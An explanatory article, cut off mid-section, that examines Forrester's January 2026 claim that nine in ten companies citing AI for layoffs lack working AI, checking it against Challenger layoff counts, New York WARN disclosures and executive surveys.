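# Forrester's warning that companies justify layoffs with AI they do not have

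## What did Forrester say, and what does the claim rest on?

Companies usually attribute layoffs to causes such as falling sales or a merger, but in 2025 and 2026 some employers cited artificial intelligence (AI). An AI-attributed layoff is a job cut for which the employer publicly names AI as a reason, whether or not AI caused it. The explanation implies that software now does the work or soon will. Skeptics suspect that many of these employers needed to save money and named AI because it sounded better, a practice they call "AI washing."

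In late April 2026, news sites reported a warning from Forrester, an American research firm, that nine out of ten companies announcing AI-driven layoffs have no mature AI ready to do the jobs they cut. The figure came from a blog post published more than three months earlier, in which a Forrester analyst described conversations with the firm's clients. It originally referred only to those clients.

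### Forrester and its clients

Forrester Research, a Nasdaq-listed company based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, sells research and advice about technology to businesses. Its 2025 revenue was $396.9 million, according to Daily Research News Online's *Forrester Shrinkage Continues* (2026). Research brought in $295.6 million of that, consulting $88.2 million and events $13.1 million.

Forrester had more than 1,700 client companies at the end of 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Some buy technology and others sell it, and no single client accounted for more than 3% of revenue. A typical contract gives a set number of a client's executives access to Forrester's research, and they can book 30-minute or 50-minute sessions with an analyst for advice. Forrester's analysts held more than 31,000 of these sessions in 2025. The conversations behind the "nine out of ten" figure presumably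 took place there.

Forrester has a commercial interest in how companies think about AI and staff. Its chief executive, George Colony, told shareholders that guiding large organizations through AI was "the biggest opportunity in the company's history." The blog post containing the well-known figure ends by urging readers to invest in their employees, starting with a measure of AI aptitude called AIQ, and to book a guidance session. J. P. Gownder, who wrote the post, also created AIQ, according to his Forrester staff profile.

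As an adviser, Forrester benefits when clients believe that AI is hard to adopt and that people need to be prepared for it. But it also sells to technology vendors, who would prefer a more optimistic message, and it forecasts that AI and automation will eliminate more than ten million American jobs by 2030. So its incentives are mixed. They are still a reason to want the count behind the number in its claim, but Forrester has not published one.

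### From a January blog post to April headlines

Forrester was already using the term "AI-washing" in the autumn of 2025 in its *Predictions 2026*, which forecast that employers would quietly reverse half of all AI-attributed layoffs.

On January 13, 2026, Forrester announced a new forecast of AI's effect on American jobs. In its press release, *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate* (2026), Forrester reported that "many companies announcing AI-related layoffs" lacked "mature, vetted AI applications" ready to fill the roles. It did not specify in the release how many companies this included.

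The number appears in a Forrester blog post that the release links to, *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030*. J. P. Gownder, a vice president and principal analyst, wrote the post and co-wrote the forecast with Michael O'Grady. Gownder described a conversation that he and his colleagues have "every week." A client says its chief executive has decided to lay off 20% of staff and replace them with AI, and asks how to do it. The analysts ask whether the company has a mature, vetted AI application ready to take over those jobs. "Nine out of 10 times, the answer is no," Gownder wrote, adding that these clients "haven't even started." He concluded that most of the layoffs were financially driven and that AI was "just the scapegoat, at least today."

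Some early coverage kept the claim in context. IT Pro's *A new study claims AI will destroy 10.4 million roles* quoted the passage about clients almost in full. Other coverage soon applied the claim to a larger group of companies. *Forrester analyst* (Çıtak, 2026), published on the technology site Dataconomy on January 19, had a summary line stating that "the majority of recent corporate job cuts" were disguised cost-cutting. That cannot follow from anything Forrester published, because employers cited AI in only about one in twenty of the US job cuts they announced in 2025.

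The wording that later became famous appeared nine days later in *AI Job Impact in the US*, Visionary Marketing's interview with Gownder. A quotation attributed to him begins by saying that nine out of ten "companies announcing AI layoffs" lack a mature AI system to put in place. The next sentence matches the blog post word for word, so the quotation may combine speech and text. Forrester's own press release had already moved from clients to "companies announcing AI-related layoffs," and the interview applied the blog's number to that larger group, so the change did not start with careless reporters in April.

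The April wave began with a Forbes article on April 27, *The Dirty Secret Behind AI Layoffs, According To Forrester*. In it, Castrillon (2026) reported that Gownder had "recently said" that nine times out of ten the answer was no when his team put the question to companies announcing AI-driven layoffs. The article's forecast and quotation both date from January, and Forrester appears to have made no separate statement about layoffs in April. It did publish a survey of 1,500 people who make decisions about AI in their companies, which it announced on April 2 in *Three Years Into GenAI, Enterprises Are Still Chasing Its True Transformative Value* (Forrester, 2026). That announcement covers slow returns on AI spending and weak AI skills and does not mention layoffs, though a reader could easily mistake the survey for the source of the claim.

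A later retelling, IBTimes UK's *The 'Dirty Secret' Behind AI Layoffs*, went further, saying that Gownder's team had "spent months asking a simple question" of companies announcing AI-driven layoffs. This sounds as if Forrester had conducted a survey, whereas Gownder had described a reply to clients who came to Forrester for help.

| Date (2026) | Source | Whom the statement covers | Share without mature AI, or with cuts in disguise |
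|---|---|---|---|
| January | Forrester, blog post | Clients who ask how to replace staff with AI | Nine times out of ten |
| January 13 | Forrester, press release | Companies announcing AI-related layoffs | "Many" |
| January 19 | Çıtak, summary line | All recent corporate job cuts | "The majority" |
| January 28 | Visionary Marketing | Companies announcing AI layoffs | Nine out of ten |
| April 27 | Castrillon | Companies announcing AI-driven layoffs, when Forrester asks them | Nine times out of ten |
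| Later | IBTimes UK | Companies announcing AI-driven layoffs, after months of asking | Nine times out of ten |

Castrillon and IBTimes UK blur the group further by opening with Nike, which had announced roughly 1,400 job cuts. Both later report that Nike's management told staff the cuts were for operational simplification and supply chain efficiency. By that account, the layoffs were not attributed to AI.

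### Why the share among callers can mislead

It matters a good deal whether the nine in ten are clients who ask for help or companies that announce layoffs, because a company's reason for calling an analyst is connected to what the analyst is counting.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 companies announce layoffs and give AI as the reason. Sixty of them have no working AI, meaning no tested system that does the work in daily operation. The other 40 have one. Companies without a system need help, so 60% of them call an analyst, which makes 36 calls. Companies with a system mostly don't need help, so only 10% of them call, which makes four. The analyst can then accurately report that 90% of the companies that called had no working AI, although the figure for all 100 companies is 60%.

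The general rule is easiest to see with odds. Among the callers in the example, companies without AI outnumber companies with it by nine to one. To get back to the odds among all 100 companies, divide by how much likelier a company without AI is to call. Here it is six times likelier (60% against 10%), and nine divided by six is 1.5, or 60 companies to 40. The same nine-to-one experience fits very different worlds:

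| How much likelier a company without working AI is to call | True share of companies without it |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 95% |
| Equally likely | 90% |
| 3 times | 75% |
| 6 times | 60% |
| 9 times | 50% |

Nobody outside Forrester knows which row applies, and Forrester may not know either. There is a decent argument for the lower rows, because the client in Gownder's story asks how to replace staff with AI, and a company that had already done so would be unlikely to ask.

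Some employers (top row) may name AI in a press release with no intention of using it to do the work, so they have no reason to pay an analyst to tell them how. If there are many of them, the companies that best fit the word "scapegoat" are missing from Forrester's callers, and the true share without working AI could be higher than nine in ten.

Conversely, Gownder's nine in ten can include clients that never publicly attribute a layoff to AI. A client whose chief executive wants to cut 20% of staff may drop the plan after the call, or go through with it without mentioning AI in public. Forrester's clients are also not a cross-section of employers, because its prices exclude most small firms. Forrester told its shareholders that the average client's contract is worth $160,000 a year.

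Gownder's "nine out of 10 times" may be an actual count or just the everyday idiom for "nearly always." It refers to conversations, and one company can have several. He gave no total and no period, and he did not explain what makes an application "mature" or "vetted." Visionary Marketing mentions "hundreds of enterprise conversations," but as background to his general view of the gap between announcements and reality. Only clients can read the full forecast report.

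An analyst who hears the same story every week has good evidence that it is common among large companies, and that some chief executives set a target for cuts before anyone has looked for the AI software. But this evidence can't show what percentage of layoffs attributed to AI fit the story.

### From "no AI is ready" to "the cuts are financial"

Gownder's nine-in-ten figure gets more attention than the inference he drew from it. He reasoned that because clients have no AI ready, most of the layoffs are financially driven and AI is a scapegoat. If the figure holds across all companies that announce such layoffs, does his conclusion follow?

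An AI-attributed layoff can come about in at least four ways, including AI already doing the work and AI serving as an excuse.

When a company attributes a layoff to AI, a working system may have taken over the work. Most people imagine this when they hear that AI has replaced someone, but it seems to have been rare in 2025. *A CCO's Guide to Layoff Messaging in the Age of AI* (2026), from the rival research firm Gartner, reports that under 1% of that year's layoffs were directly tied to productivity gains from AI. That percentage is of all layoffs, including the great majority for which nobody mentioned AI. If Gartner's base is similar to the one behind the "one in twenty" figure for cuts that employers attributed to AI, then at most about a fifth of those cuts were tied to realized gains. This is a rough calculation across two firms' methods, but it is consistent with Gownder's claim that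 working systems were the exception.

The employer may instead have cut jobs because it expects AI to do the work later. It may have a limited trial running, or only a plan. *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it 'AI Washing'?* (Rumage, 2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 60% said they had reduced headcount in anticipation of AI. Only 2% said they had made large reductions because of AI they had actually put to use. Executives may flatter themselves in such answers, but if even half of them meant it, cuts in anticipation are too common to leave out of the argument.

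A company may also cut jobs to help fund heavy AI spending on chips, data centers or software, whether or not AI ever does the work of the people who left. Gartner's research indicates that many AI initiatives are funded this way, as Woollacott (2026) reports in *Workforce cuts risk undermining AI investments*. These cuts are financial, and AI is also their real cause.

Finally, a company may cite AI for layoffs it would have made anyway, because sales fell or because it hired too many people a few years earlier. In the strict sense, AI washing means naming AI as the reason for a cut that has another cause.

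| How the layoff came about | Did the company have working AI when it cut? | Would it have made the cut without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| A working system took over the work | Yes | No |
| Cut in anticipation of AI | No, or only a pilot | Probably not |
| Cut to fund AI | Makes no difference | Probably not |
| AI is only the stated reason | Usually no | Yes |

Gownder asks clients whether they have a mature AI application ready. A "no" rules out a working system but leaves the other three possibilities open. Showing that AI is a scapegoat requires knowing what the company would have done if AI didn't exist. The word "financially" doesn't settle this, since a company that replaces its call center with an AI system that works perfectly also does so to save money.

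Gownder's anecdote is some evidence against his conclusion. A client who asks "how do we do that?" seems to intend to do it, and an employer using AI only as a cover story would have no use for the answer. The conversation appears to describe a badly prepared job cut made in anticipation of AI.

A better argument for Gownder's claim than the nine in ten figure starts from the detail that the clients "haven't even started." In the interview with Visionary Marketing, he estimated that a company needs 18 to 24 months to set up a system that performs the tasks of the people it let go, "if it works at all." Someone has to do the work in the meantime. A chief executive who orders a 20% cut before anyone has chosen a tool cannot have based the 20% on what the tool can do. The figure most likely came from a budget. This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't rule out that a chief executive who overestimates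 AI picked a round number in good faith.

He also told the interviewer of companies that fire people "because of AI" and then, three weeks later, hire a team in India because labor there is much cheaper. This is stronger evidence, since three weeks is too short to build a system, try it and find that it fails. It is hard to believe that such a company ever expected software to do the job. But Gownder named no companies and did not say how often he had seen this happen.

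Forrester's definition of AI washing makes the step look easier than it is. Rumage explains that the term, modeled on "greenwashing," first described companies that falsely claimed to use AI in their products or operations. It later came to cover employers who blame AI for job cuts. A company can do one without the other. For example, a firm with excellent AI in its products may still misstate why it laid off its accountants.

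For layoffs, Forrester's press release defined AI washing as "attributing financially motivated cuts to future AI implementation." An employer that loses its biggest customer, lets 200 people go and tells the press that AI will take over their tasks fits this definition. So does a healthy employer that lets 200 people go because its managers sincerely expect a chatbot to handle their work by next year and save a lot of money. Both have financial motives, and both point to AI that does not exist yet. The second employer may be making a serious mistake, but only the first has misstated its reason.

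If Forrester's analysts apply their definition of AI washing as written, much of what they count could be honest over-optimism, though readers who see the term in a headline will probably think of deception.

### The forecast that came with the claim

The January announcement was mainly about how many jobs AI will eliminate in the years ahead. Gownder and O'Grady expect AI and automation together to eliminate 6.1% of US jobs, or 10.4 million, by 2030. The blog post compares this with the 8.7 million jobs the country lost in the Great Recession, with the caution that those losses were cyclical while jobs lost to AI would be gone for good. They expect generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code, to strongly change a further 20% of jobs without eliminating them. Generative AI accounts for 50% of the job losses in the new forecast, up from 29% in Forrester's 2023 version. Robots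 and other kinds of automation account for the rest.

Forrester described its headline figure in two incompatible ways. The subtitle of the press release gives it as 6% of "jobs in the US," while the first paragraph gives it as "6% of total US job losses, equating to 10.4 million roles," which IT Pro repeated. The subtitle is correct. If 10.4 million were 6% of all job losses, Americans would lose about 173 million jobs by 2030, roughly as many as the country has. If it is 6.1% of all jobs, the total number of jobs is about 170 million, which is plausible. Forrester's 2023 forecast also used a share of all jobs. It gave 2.4 million lost jobs as 1.5% of the total, which implies a total of about 160 million.

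The forecast and the "nine out of ten" remark rest on different material, although they appeared together and news stories tend to present them as parts of one finding. Gownder told Visionary Marketing that he and O'Grady based the forecast on O*NET, a US government database that lists the skills and tasks involved in more than 800 occupations. They compared those tasks with what AI can do now and what they expect it to do, and predicted larger losses where the overlap was larger. The method he described does not include conversations with clients. A reader could therefore accept one claim and reject the other.

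Gownder bases his case against a bigger and faster loss of jobs on productivity, the amount that workers produce per hour. If AI were replacing people on a large scale, fewer workers would be producing the same amount, so output per worker would have to jump, and he sees no jump. By his figures, American productivity grew by 2.7% a year from 1947 to 1973 and by 1.8% a year in the current business cycle, or 2.2% counting only the period since ChatGPT came out. This is a fair argument against the idea that AI had already replaced a large share of office workers across the country by the start of 2026. It doesn't help in judging a particular employer, because a few thousand jobs lost to software would not show up in a national average.

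Forrester's forecasts have also changed considerably. In his blog post, Gownder mocks the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton for saying in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. In 2019, Forrester itself projected that AI would eliminate 29% of American jobs and create the equivalent of 13%, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence will obliterate these jobs by 2030* (2019). BigDATAwire (2023) reported that Forrester had lowered the projected loss to 4.9% by 2030, and the figure is now 6.1%.

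The latest rise comes entirely from generative AI. Forrester's 2023 percentages work out at about 7.8 million lost jobs, 2.4 million from generative AI and 5.4 million from older kinds of automation. In the new forecast, made a little over two years later, each accounts for 5.2 million.

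## How many layoffs do employers attribute to AI?

Forrester published no count of layoffs. News stories that give one usually take it from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that employers pay to help laid-off staff find new work. Every month the firm adds up the job cuts US employers announce, and since 2023 it has tracked AI as a separate reason. In 2025 employers attributed 54,836 of 1,206,374 announced cuts (under 5%) to AI, according to the firm's *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026). From January to November 2026 they attributed 142,393 of 692,510 (about 21%) to AI, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

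These are counts of planned layoffs, sorted by the reason the employer gave, not counts of people whom AI has replaced.

### How Challenger counts

Challenger does not establish whether an announced cut took place or, where the employer named AI, whether software took over the work. When an employer announces a range or a multiyear plan, the firm "records the announced figure," according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026). It assigns cuts to a state by the location of the layoff or the company's headquarters, depending on the announcement. The cuts include some workers who will take early retirement or a similar offer, according to a note in the December 2025 report.

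CME Group (2026), an exchange operator that explains economic releases to traders, gives further reasons to treat the count with care. A "job cut" can be a vacancy that the employer decides not to fill. It can happen at once or over months, or may never happen if circumstances change. CME Group also warns that the count doesn't separate layoffs from attrition, where an employer does not replace people who leave, and that it misses jobs that employers eliminate in small batches over a longer time.

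Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told Fortune (2026) about research on "phantom layoffs," which companies announced because investors liked the news but then did not carry out. He said investors caught on a few decades ago, so the research is a reason for caution but not evidence about 2026.

Two cases from July 2026 show how Challenger decides which job cuts to count under AI. Visa described a 7% cut as part of a drive for efficiency, with AI changing how people do their jobs, and Challenger counted it under AI. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated 12 nursing jobs in utilization review (checking whether a treatment is necessary) after adopting software from Datavant. The nurses' union said the hospital was replacing people with AI. Hospital leaders called that misleading, and the hospital did not make clear which product it was using, so Challenger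 put the 12 jobs under "Technological Update (possibly AI)."

Both decisions follow the firm's rule, since Visa named AI and Montefiore didn't. The AI total therefore includes an employer that expected AI to change its work and leaves out one that had already adopted new software. The total can't confirm or refute Forrester's claim, because it includes any employer that mentions AI, whether that employer has a working system, only a plan, or just an excuse.

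The job cuts listed by reason in Challenger's 2025 table add up to exactly 1,206,374, so each job is counted under only one reason. Employers often give several. If a company names weak sales, high costs and AI in the same announcement, Challenger has to decide which reason to count each job under, and this can raise or lower the AI figure. Some of the 133,611 cuts listed under "restructuring" in 2025 may also have involved AI.

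### The monthly figures

| 2026 | All announced cuts | AI-attributed cuts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to July | 477,033 | 112,713 | 24% |
| August and September | 96,162 | 7,423 | 8% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

(The row for August and September is what remains after subtracting the other months from the total.)

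AI was the reason employers gave most often for job cuts for five months in a row up to July. AI-attributed cuts peaked in May, at 38,579 of 97,006, according to CME Group. They had fallen to almost none by October, then rose in November to more than sixteen times October's figure. The lowest recent month was December 2025, with 142 nationwide.

A few very large announcements may account for most of the AI total. That would explain the sixteenfold change between October and November better than a sudden improvement in AI's ability to do people's jobs. It would also mean that one company's wording in a press release can visibly change the national figure.

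International Business Times' *Nearly 700,000 US Job Cuts Were Announced In 2026* (2026) gives the same AI figures for October and November as Human Resources Director, and they fit Challenger's earlier reports. Challenger had counted 184,538 AI-attributed cuts since 2023 by the end of July and 214,218 by the end of November, an increase of 29,680. The count for 2026 alone grew by the same amount, from 112,713 to 142,393.

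### Why the share rose to 21%

AI's share of announced cuts went up for two reasons, and only one of them has to do with AI.

| January to November | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-attributed cuts | 54,694 | 142,393 | 2.6 times as many |
| All announced cuts | 1,170,821 | 692,510 | Down 41% |
| AI's share | 4.7% | 20.6% | 4.4 times as large |

If employers had announced as many total cuts in 2026 as in the same months of 2025, the 142,393 AI-attributed cuts would have been 12% of the total. If AI-attributed cuts had instead stayed at their 2025 level while all other cuts fell as they did, AI's share would still have risen from 4.7% to 9.0%.

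The fall in the total had little to do with companies' views on AI. About nine-tenths of the net decline came from government, retail and warehousing. In 2025 the leading reason in Challenger's table was DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive, with 293,753 cuts to the federal workforce and its contractors. Nothing comparable happened in 2026, and *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), the firm's announcement of its November count, shows that government cuts fell by 92% to 23,794. Cuts in retail and warehousing each fell by 77%.

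Excluding the government sector makes the comparison between the two years fairer. Outside government, announced cuts fell by only 22%, from about 863,000 to 669,000, and the AI share rose from 6% to 21% (assuming that no government employer cited AI). That rise is still large, but a headline that compares 21% for 2026 with 5% for 2025 exaggerates it somewhat, because the 2025 figure includes a very large one-off government cut that no one would have attributed to AI.

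Employers' greater willingness to name AI may explain part of the rest. In 2025 Challenger labeled 20,219 cuts "possibly AI," which it uses when an employer gives new technology as the main reason and only hints at AI. In the first seven months of 2026 the label covered 12 jobs, all at Montefiore. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said in the July report that companies' messaging on AI had "swung from hedging to aggressively citing it."

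If every employer behind a "possibly AI" cut in 2025 would have named AI openly a year later, the comparable figure for January to November 2025 would be 74,913, and the increase to 142,393 would be 90% instead of 160%. The change of label could explain at most that difference, so the remaining near-doubling needs another explanation.

### Procter & Gamble's plan for 2030

Much of the November figure came from announcements outside the technology industry. Andy Challenger said that consumer product makers and insurers were now citing AI and tying it to long-term plans. The firm gave as examples Procter & Gamble, which makes household goods, and the insurer Allstate.

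On November 19, 2026, Procter & Gamble told investors that it would cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs by 2030. The cuts include contractors and are part of a continuing effort to lower supply-chain costs, according to Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026), a Dow Jones report. The company expects annual productivity savings of $1.8 billion by the end of the decade, partly from the smaller workforce. The affected areas had 52,000 employees in 35 countries, according to an earlier company filing cited in trend.at's *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026).

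On those figures, the plan would eliminate between 10,400 and 15,600 jobs, plus any contractors not included in the 52,000. Challenger's rule is to record the announced figure in the month of the announcement, and it appears to have done so in November. That month it counted 16,807 cuts in consumer products, the sector's highest monthly total since at least 2012, and 15,790 cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters. Ohio employers had announced 8,547 cuts in the first seven months of the year.

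The Ohio figure suggests that the firm more likely used the high end of the range, though something in between is possible. If it recorded 10,400 jobs, other employers in the state announced almost 5,400 in November, more than four times the state's usual monthly total, compared with about 200 if it recorded 15,600.

This one plan may therefore make up most of November's AI total. Human Resources Director reports that the company named AI among its reasons, but it is not certain that Challenger counted the whole plan under AI. If it did, the plan accounts for between half and three-quarters of the 20,992, and the month's AI figure without it would be between 5,400 and 10,600.

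The plan does not fit well in a monthly count of US layoffs. The target covers the company's global workforce (Business Quarter, *P&G targets major manufacturing workforce reductions*, 2026), so many of the jobs are presumably abroad. Spread evenly over four years, it comes to roughly 220 to 325 jobs a month, and the company could achieve part of that by not replacing people who retire. Challenger's August count may also include some of the same jobs. Consumer products led all sectors that month, with Procter & Gamble among the largest announcements, according to CME Group. Any jobs in both the August announcement and the 2030 plan are counted twice in the year's total.

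It is also unclear whether AI is the right label. In the Dow Jones report, Procter & Gamble's head of product supply, Luc Reynaert, talks about automation and digitizing the supply chain. A robot that stacks boxes is automation but may involve little of what people now mean by AI. Challenger counts automation separately, with 1,353 cuts in the first seven months of 2026, and a company's mention of AI can be enough to put thousands of jobs in the AI category instead.

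In the terms used earlier, most of the plan is a cut in anticipation, because the company has said what it expects to need in 2030 and nobody can check today whether the machines will do the work by then. This doesn't make the plan dishonest, and a company that gives its staff four years' notice of a target is arguably treating them better than one that surprises them.

### Allstate, where some of the AI is running

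Allstate also cited AI as a factor in its job cuts. Those cuts helped raise the insurance industry's announced total for November to 5,711, the most Challenger has recorded for the industry in one month. The previous record was 5,459, set in November 2008 during the financial crisis. Even if all 5,711 cuts were Allstate's, they would make up little more than a quarter of the month's AI-attributed cuts.

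Unlike Procter & Gamble, Allstate described a system already in use. A few weeks before the November count came out, its chief executive, Thomas Wilson, told investors that the company's AI assistant, ALLIE, had expanded to handle millions of service calls and would gain further capabilities in early 2027 (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Allstate's AI assistant ALLIE is scaling to millions of calls*, 2026). The company's own description doesn't show that the people who lose their jobs used to take those calls. It is still better evidence than a target for 2030, but Challenger's total counts a job at either company equally.

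### How the count compares with all layoffs

The official figures make it very hard to believe that AI is behind a fifth of American layoffs, though readers may conclude this from the 21%.

Every week, the government publishes the number of people who newly claimed unemployment benefits after losing their jobs. At the start of December 2026 the latest figure was 181,000, the lowest since 1969, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026). Even that low figure was more than twice the number of job cuts employers announced in all of November, and it exceeded the 142,393 cuts they attributed to AI in eleven months.

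The two figures don't measure the same thing, since some people claim benefits during a temporary layoff and others lose their jobs and never claim, but the gap between them is too large for this to matter much. Most layoffs happen at small firms or a few people at a time, without an announcement that Challenger would pick up. The 21% is a share of announced cuts, which come mostly from large employers. Applying it to everyone who loses a job would require evidence that small employers cite AI as often.

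News reports sometimes describe planned job cuts as if they had already happened. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), a story from The Hill, reported that employers "shed 75,321 jobs" in November. Based on the figures above, more than 10,000 of those were probably jobs that Procter & Gamble plans to cut over the next four years, some of them outside the United States.

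AI may have eliminated some jobs despite the low number of claims, because the claims, like the productivity figures, are too coarse to show a few thousand jobs lost to software. An employer can also use AI to avoid hiring, which produces neither a layoff announcement nor a claim.

### The question on New York's layoff form

Federal and state law require larger employers to give advance notice of a mass layoff, known as a WARN notice after the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act. Employers can give any reason they like for a layoff in a press release, but since March 2025 New York has also required them to state on its WARN form whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed.

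By the end of January 2026, about 160 employers had filed some 750 notices, and none of the employers had answered yes. *Six Data Points That Prove AI Is Not Behind the 2025 Layoff*, a blog post from the software vendor SoftwareSeni, gives the exact number as 162 companies, whose notices covered 28,300 workers. It quotes Bloomberg Tax's report that Amazon and Goldman Sachs were among them.

The long run of "no" answers doesn't prove that AI wasn't behind the layoffs, although the post treats it as proof, as its title indicates. Most of the employers surely answered "no" because technology had nothing to do with their layoffs. Even in public, where they were free to cite AI, employers attributed only about one in twenty of the cuts they announced in 2025 to it, so one would expect most answers to be "no".

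None of the 162 employers said yes. If a certain share of employers would truthfully answer yes, and each answers independently of the others, the chance of that result is (1 − share)^162.

| Share of employers for whom "yes" is true | Chance that all 162 say no, if all answer truthfully |
|---|---|
| 1% | 20% |
| 2% | 4% |
| 5% | 0.02% |

If technology had contributed to layoffs at one employer in twenty, it would be nearly impossible for none to report it without some untrue answers, but at one in a hundred, zero reports would be unremarkable. The national figure of one in twenty is a share of jobs, and AI-attributed cuts seem to come from a small number of large announcements. The share of employers is probably well below 5%, so the zero is weaker evidence of untrue answers than it first appears.

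The result also covers only March 2025 to January 2026, before employers announced most of the AI-attributed cuts of 2026. A company that hedged about AI in 2025 and then proudly cited it as a reason for layoffs in May 2026 would be a much better test.

Some employers could also answer no in good faith because of how New York phrased the question. It covers automation, which includes far more than AI, but its wording about what caused the layoffs is narrow. A company that cuts staff because it expects AI to do their work next year may reasonably say that no innovation has contributed yet. A company that cuts staff to pay for data centers may say the same, although it would have kept them if AI didn't exist. Either company could truthfully tell investors that AI was the reason for the layoffs and still answer no to the state in good faith.

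Amazon left the box empty when it cut 660 jobs in New York, which was consistent with its public explanation. It gave "economic" reasons on the form, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had denied that AI was driving the company's layoffs in the autumn of 2025. Amazon is still the usual example of an employer whose form contradicts its public statements, because Jassy had also said that he expected AI to shrink the corporate workforce. An employer would contradict itself if it publicly blamed AI for a particular layoff, included New York workers in it and then answered no on the form. The total of zero doesn't show whether any employer did this.

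Employers may also fear the consequences of answering yes on the New York form. The notice goes to state officials, and unions, journalists and lawyers can use it afterwards, whereas a press release is partly for investors, who may like to hear about AI. Andy Challenger said in the July report that naming AI can win over investors but drive away current and future employees. An employer gains nothing by answering yes on the form, so a cautious lawyer would advise answering no wherever the facts allow it.

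Little stops an employer from answering falsely. SoftwareSeni mentions penalties of $500 a day for employers that do not comply with the WARN law, but a missing notice is far easier to detect than a false reason. To prove an answer false, the state would need to find out why the employer's managers cut jobs, and they may have had several reasons or disagreed among themselves.

The question is narrow, answers go unchecked, and employers fear the consequences of a "yes", so "no" is the easy answer for any employer in doubt. New York's result is therefore decent evidence that technology was the clear and undisputed cause of few large layoffs in the state before February 2026. It is much weaker evidence about employers that cut jobs in anticipation of AI, which are the ones Forrester described. Lawmakers have since proposed bills to widen such disclosure. Andy Challenger expects companies to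 word their announcements more carefully as these rules take shape, which he said would make AI's effect on jobs harder to track.

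## What do surveys and employment data say about AI and job cuts?

Executives have less reason to impress investors, and less to fear from lawyers, when they answer a researcher's questionnaire than when their companies issue a press release or fill in a state form. Several groups of researchers have surveyed executives about AI and jobs since late 2025, and the results look contradictory. In one survey, 60% of executives said their companies had cut jobs in anticipation of AI, while in another, about 90% said AI had not affected employment at their companies.

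### Large cuts, with and without working AI

Davenport and Srinivasan (2026), in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential—Not Its Performance*, come closest to testing Forrester's claim. They polled 1,006 executives around the world in December 2025 and published the results in Harvard Business Review. Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, a newsletter article, quotes the main figures:

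| What the company had done | Share of executives |
|---|---|
| Made low to moderate job cuts in anticipation of AI | 39% |
| Made large job cuts in anticipation of AI | 21% |
| Hired fewer people in anticipation of AI | 29% |
| Made large job cuts because of AI already in use | 2% |

These answers allow a rough check on Gownder's "nine out of ten." If no company gave both answers, 23% had made large cuts because of AI, including 21% that had made them in anticipation. The second group is 91% of the first, which is close to Gownder's figure, and this estimate doesn't depend on which companies call Forrester for advice.

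The close match is partly luck, because the 2% is only about 20 executives. Ten more or fewer could move the 91% as low as 88% or as high as 95%. The executives were also describing their own companies, and nobody inspected the software. A company that cut jobs in anticipation of AI may have had a pilot under way or a working system in another department.

Forrester's claim is also about companies that announce AI-driven layoffs, and many companies in this poll probably never mentioned AI in public. Employers attributed under 5% of the job cuts they announced in the US in 2025 to AI, while 60% of these executives said their companies had cut jobs because of what they expected from it. The first figure is a share of US job cuts and the second a share of companies worldwide, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many managers cut jobs with AI in mind and then gave the public another reason,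 or none, which would be the opposite of AI washing. The real gap would be smaller if some executives overstated AI's role in their job cuts when they answered the poll.

In a later report, which Human Resources Director's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* summarizes, Davenport and Srinivasan wrote that "actual or planned" cuts in anticipation of AI were thirty times the number from AI in use. The "thirty" appears to be 60% divided by 2%, which compares cuts of every size made in anticipation of AI with only the large cuts from AI in use. Counting only large cuts in both groups gives about ten to one. Both ratios compare numbers of companies, not numbers of jobs.

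The summary also says that 90% of organizations had reduced or frozen hiring in anticipation of AI. The three "anticipation" rows in the table add up to 89%, so the 90% figure probably includes companies that laid people off as well as those that only slowed hiring.

In the later report, 45% of the executives nevertheless said they were getting a great deal of value from their AI tools, and another 45% said they were getting a moderate amount. A company can truthfully say this even if it has no AI ready to take over a job, because a tool can be valuable without replacing anyone, for example by helping a lawyer draft contracts faster.

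Gartner says under 1% of 2025 layoffs came directly from AI productivity gains. This seems to support Gownder too, but that depends on which layoffs Gartner counted. If it counted the announced cuts that Challenger recorded, the rough calculation above holds, and at most about a fifth of the AI-attributed cuts came from such gains. If it counted all US layoffs, the base is many times larger. Even at the recent low of 181,000 new unemployment claims a week, Americans would file more than nine million in a year, and 1% of that is over 90,000. AI could then have taken over all 54,836 jobs that employers said they were cutting because of it in 2025, and Gartner's figure would still be correct.

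Gartner published no base or method with the number, so it is weak evidence. Gartner (2026) gave a different impression in June 2026, when it told heads of human resources that "AI-driven productivity gains are leading to workforce reductions," particularly in early-career roles. The statements may both be true, since one is about 2025 and a "reduction" can include jobs that a company leaves unfilled.

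### How many jobs finance chiefs expected to lose

Researchers who ask how many jobs AI has affected, and not just whether a company has cut any, find small effects. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 senior finance executives at US companies around the end of 2025, mostly through a regular survey run by Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. The executives were asked how much AI had changed their company's total employment in 2025 and how much they expected it to in 2026. They chose from answer ranges between a fall of more than 10% and a rise of more than 10%.

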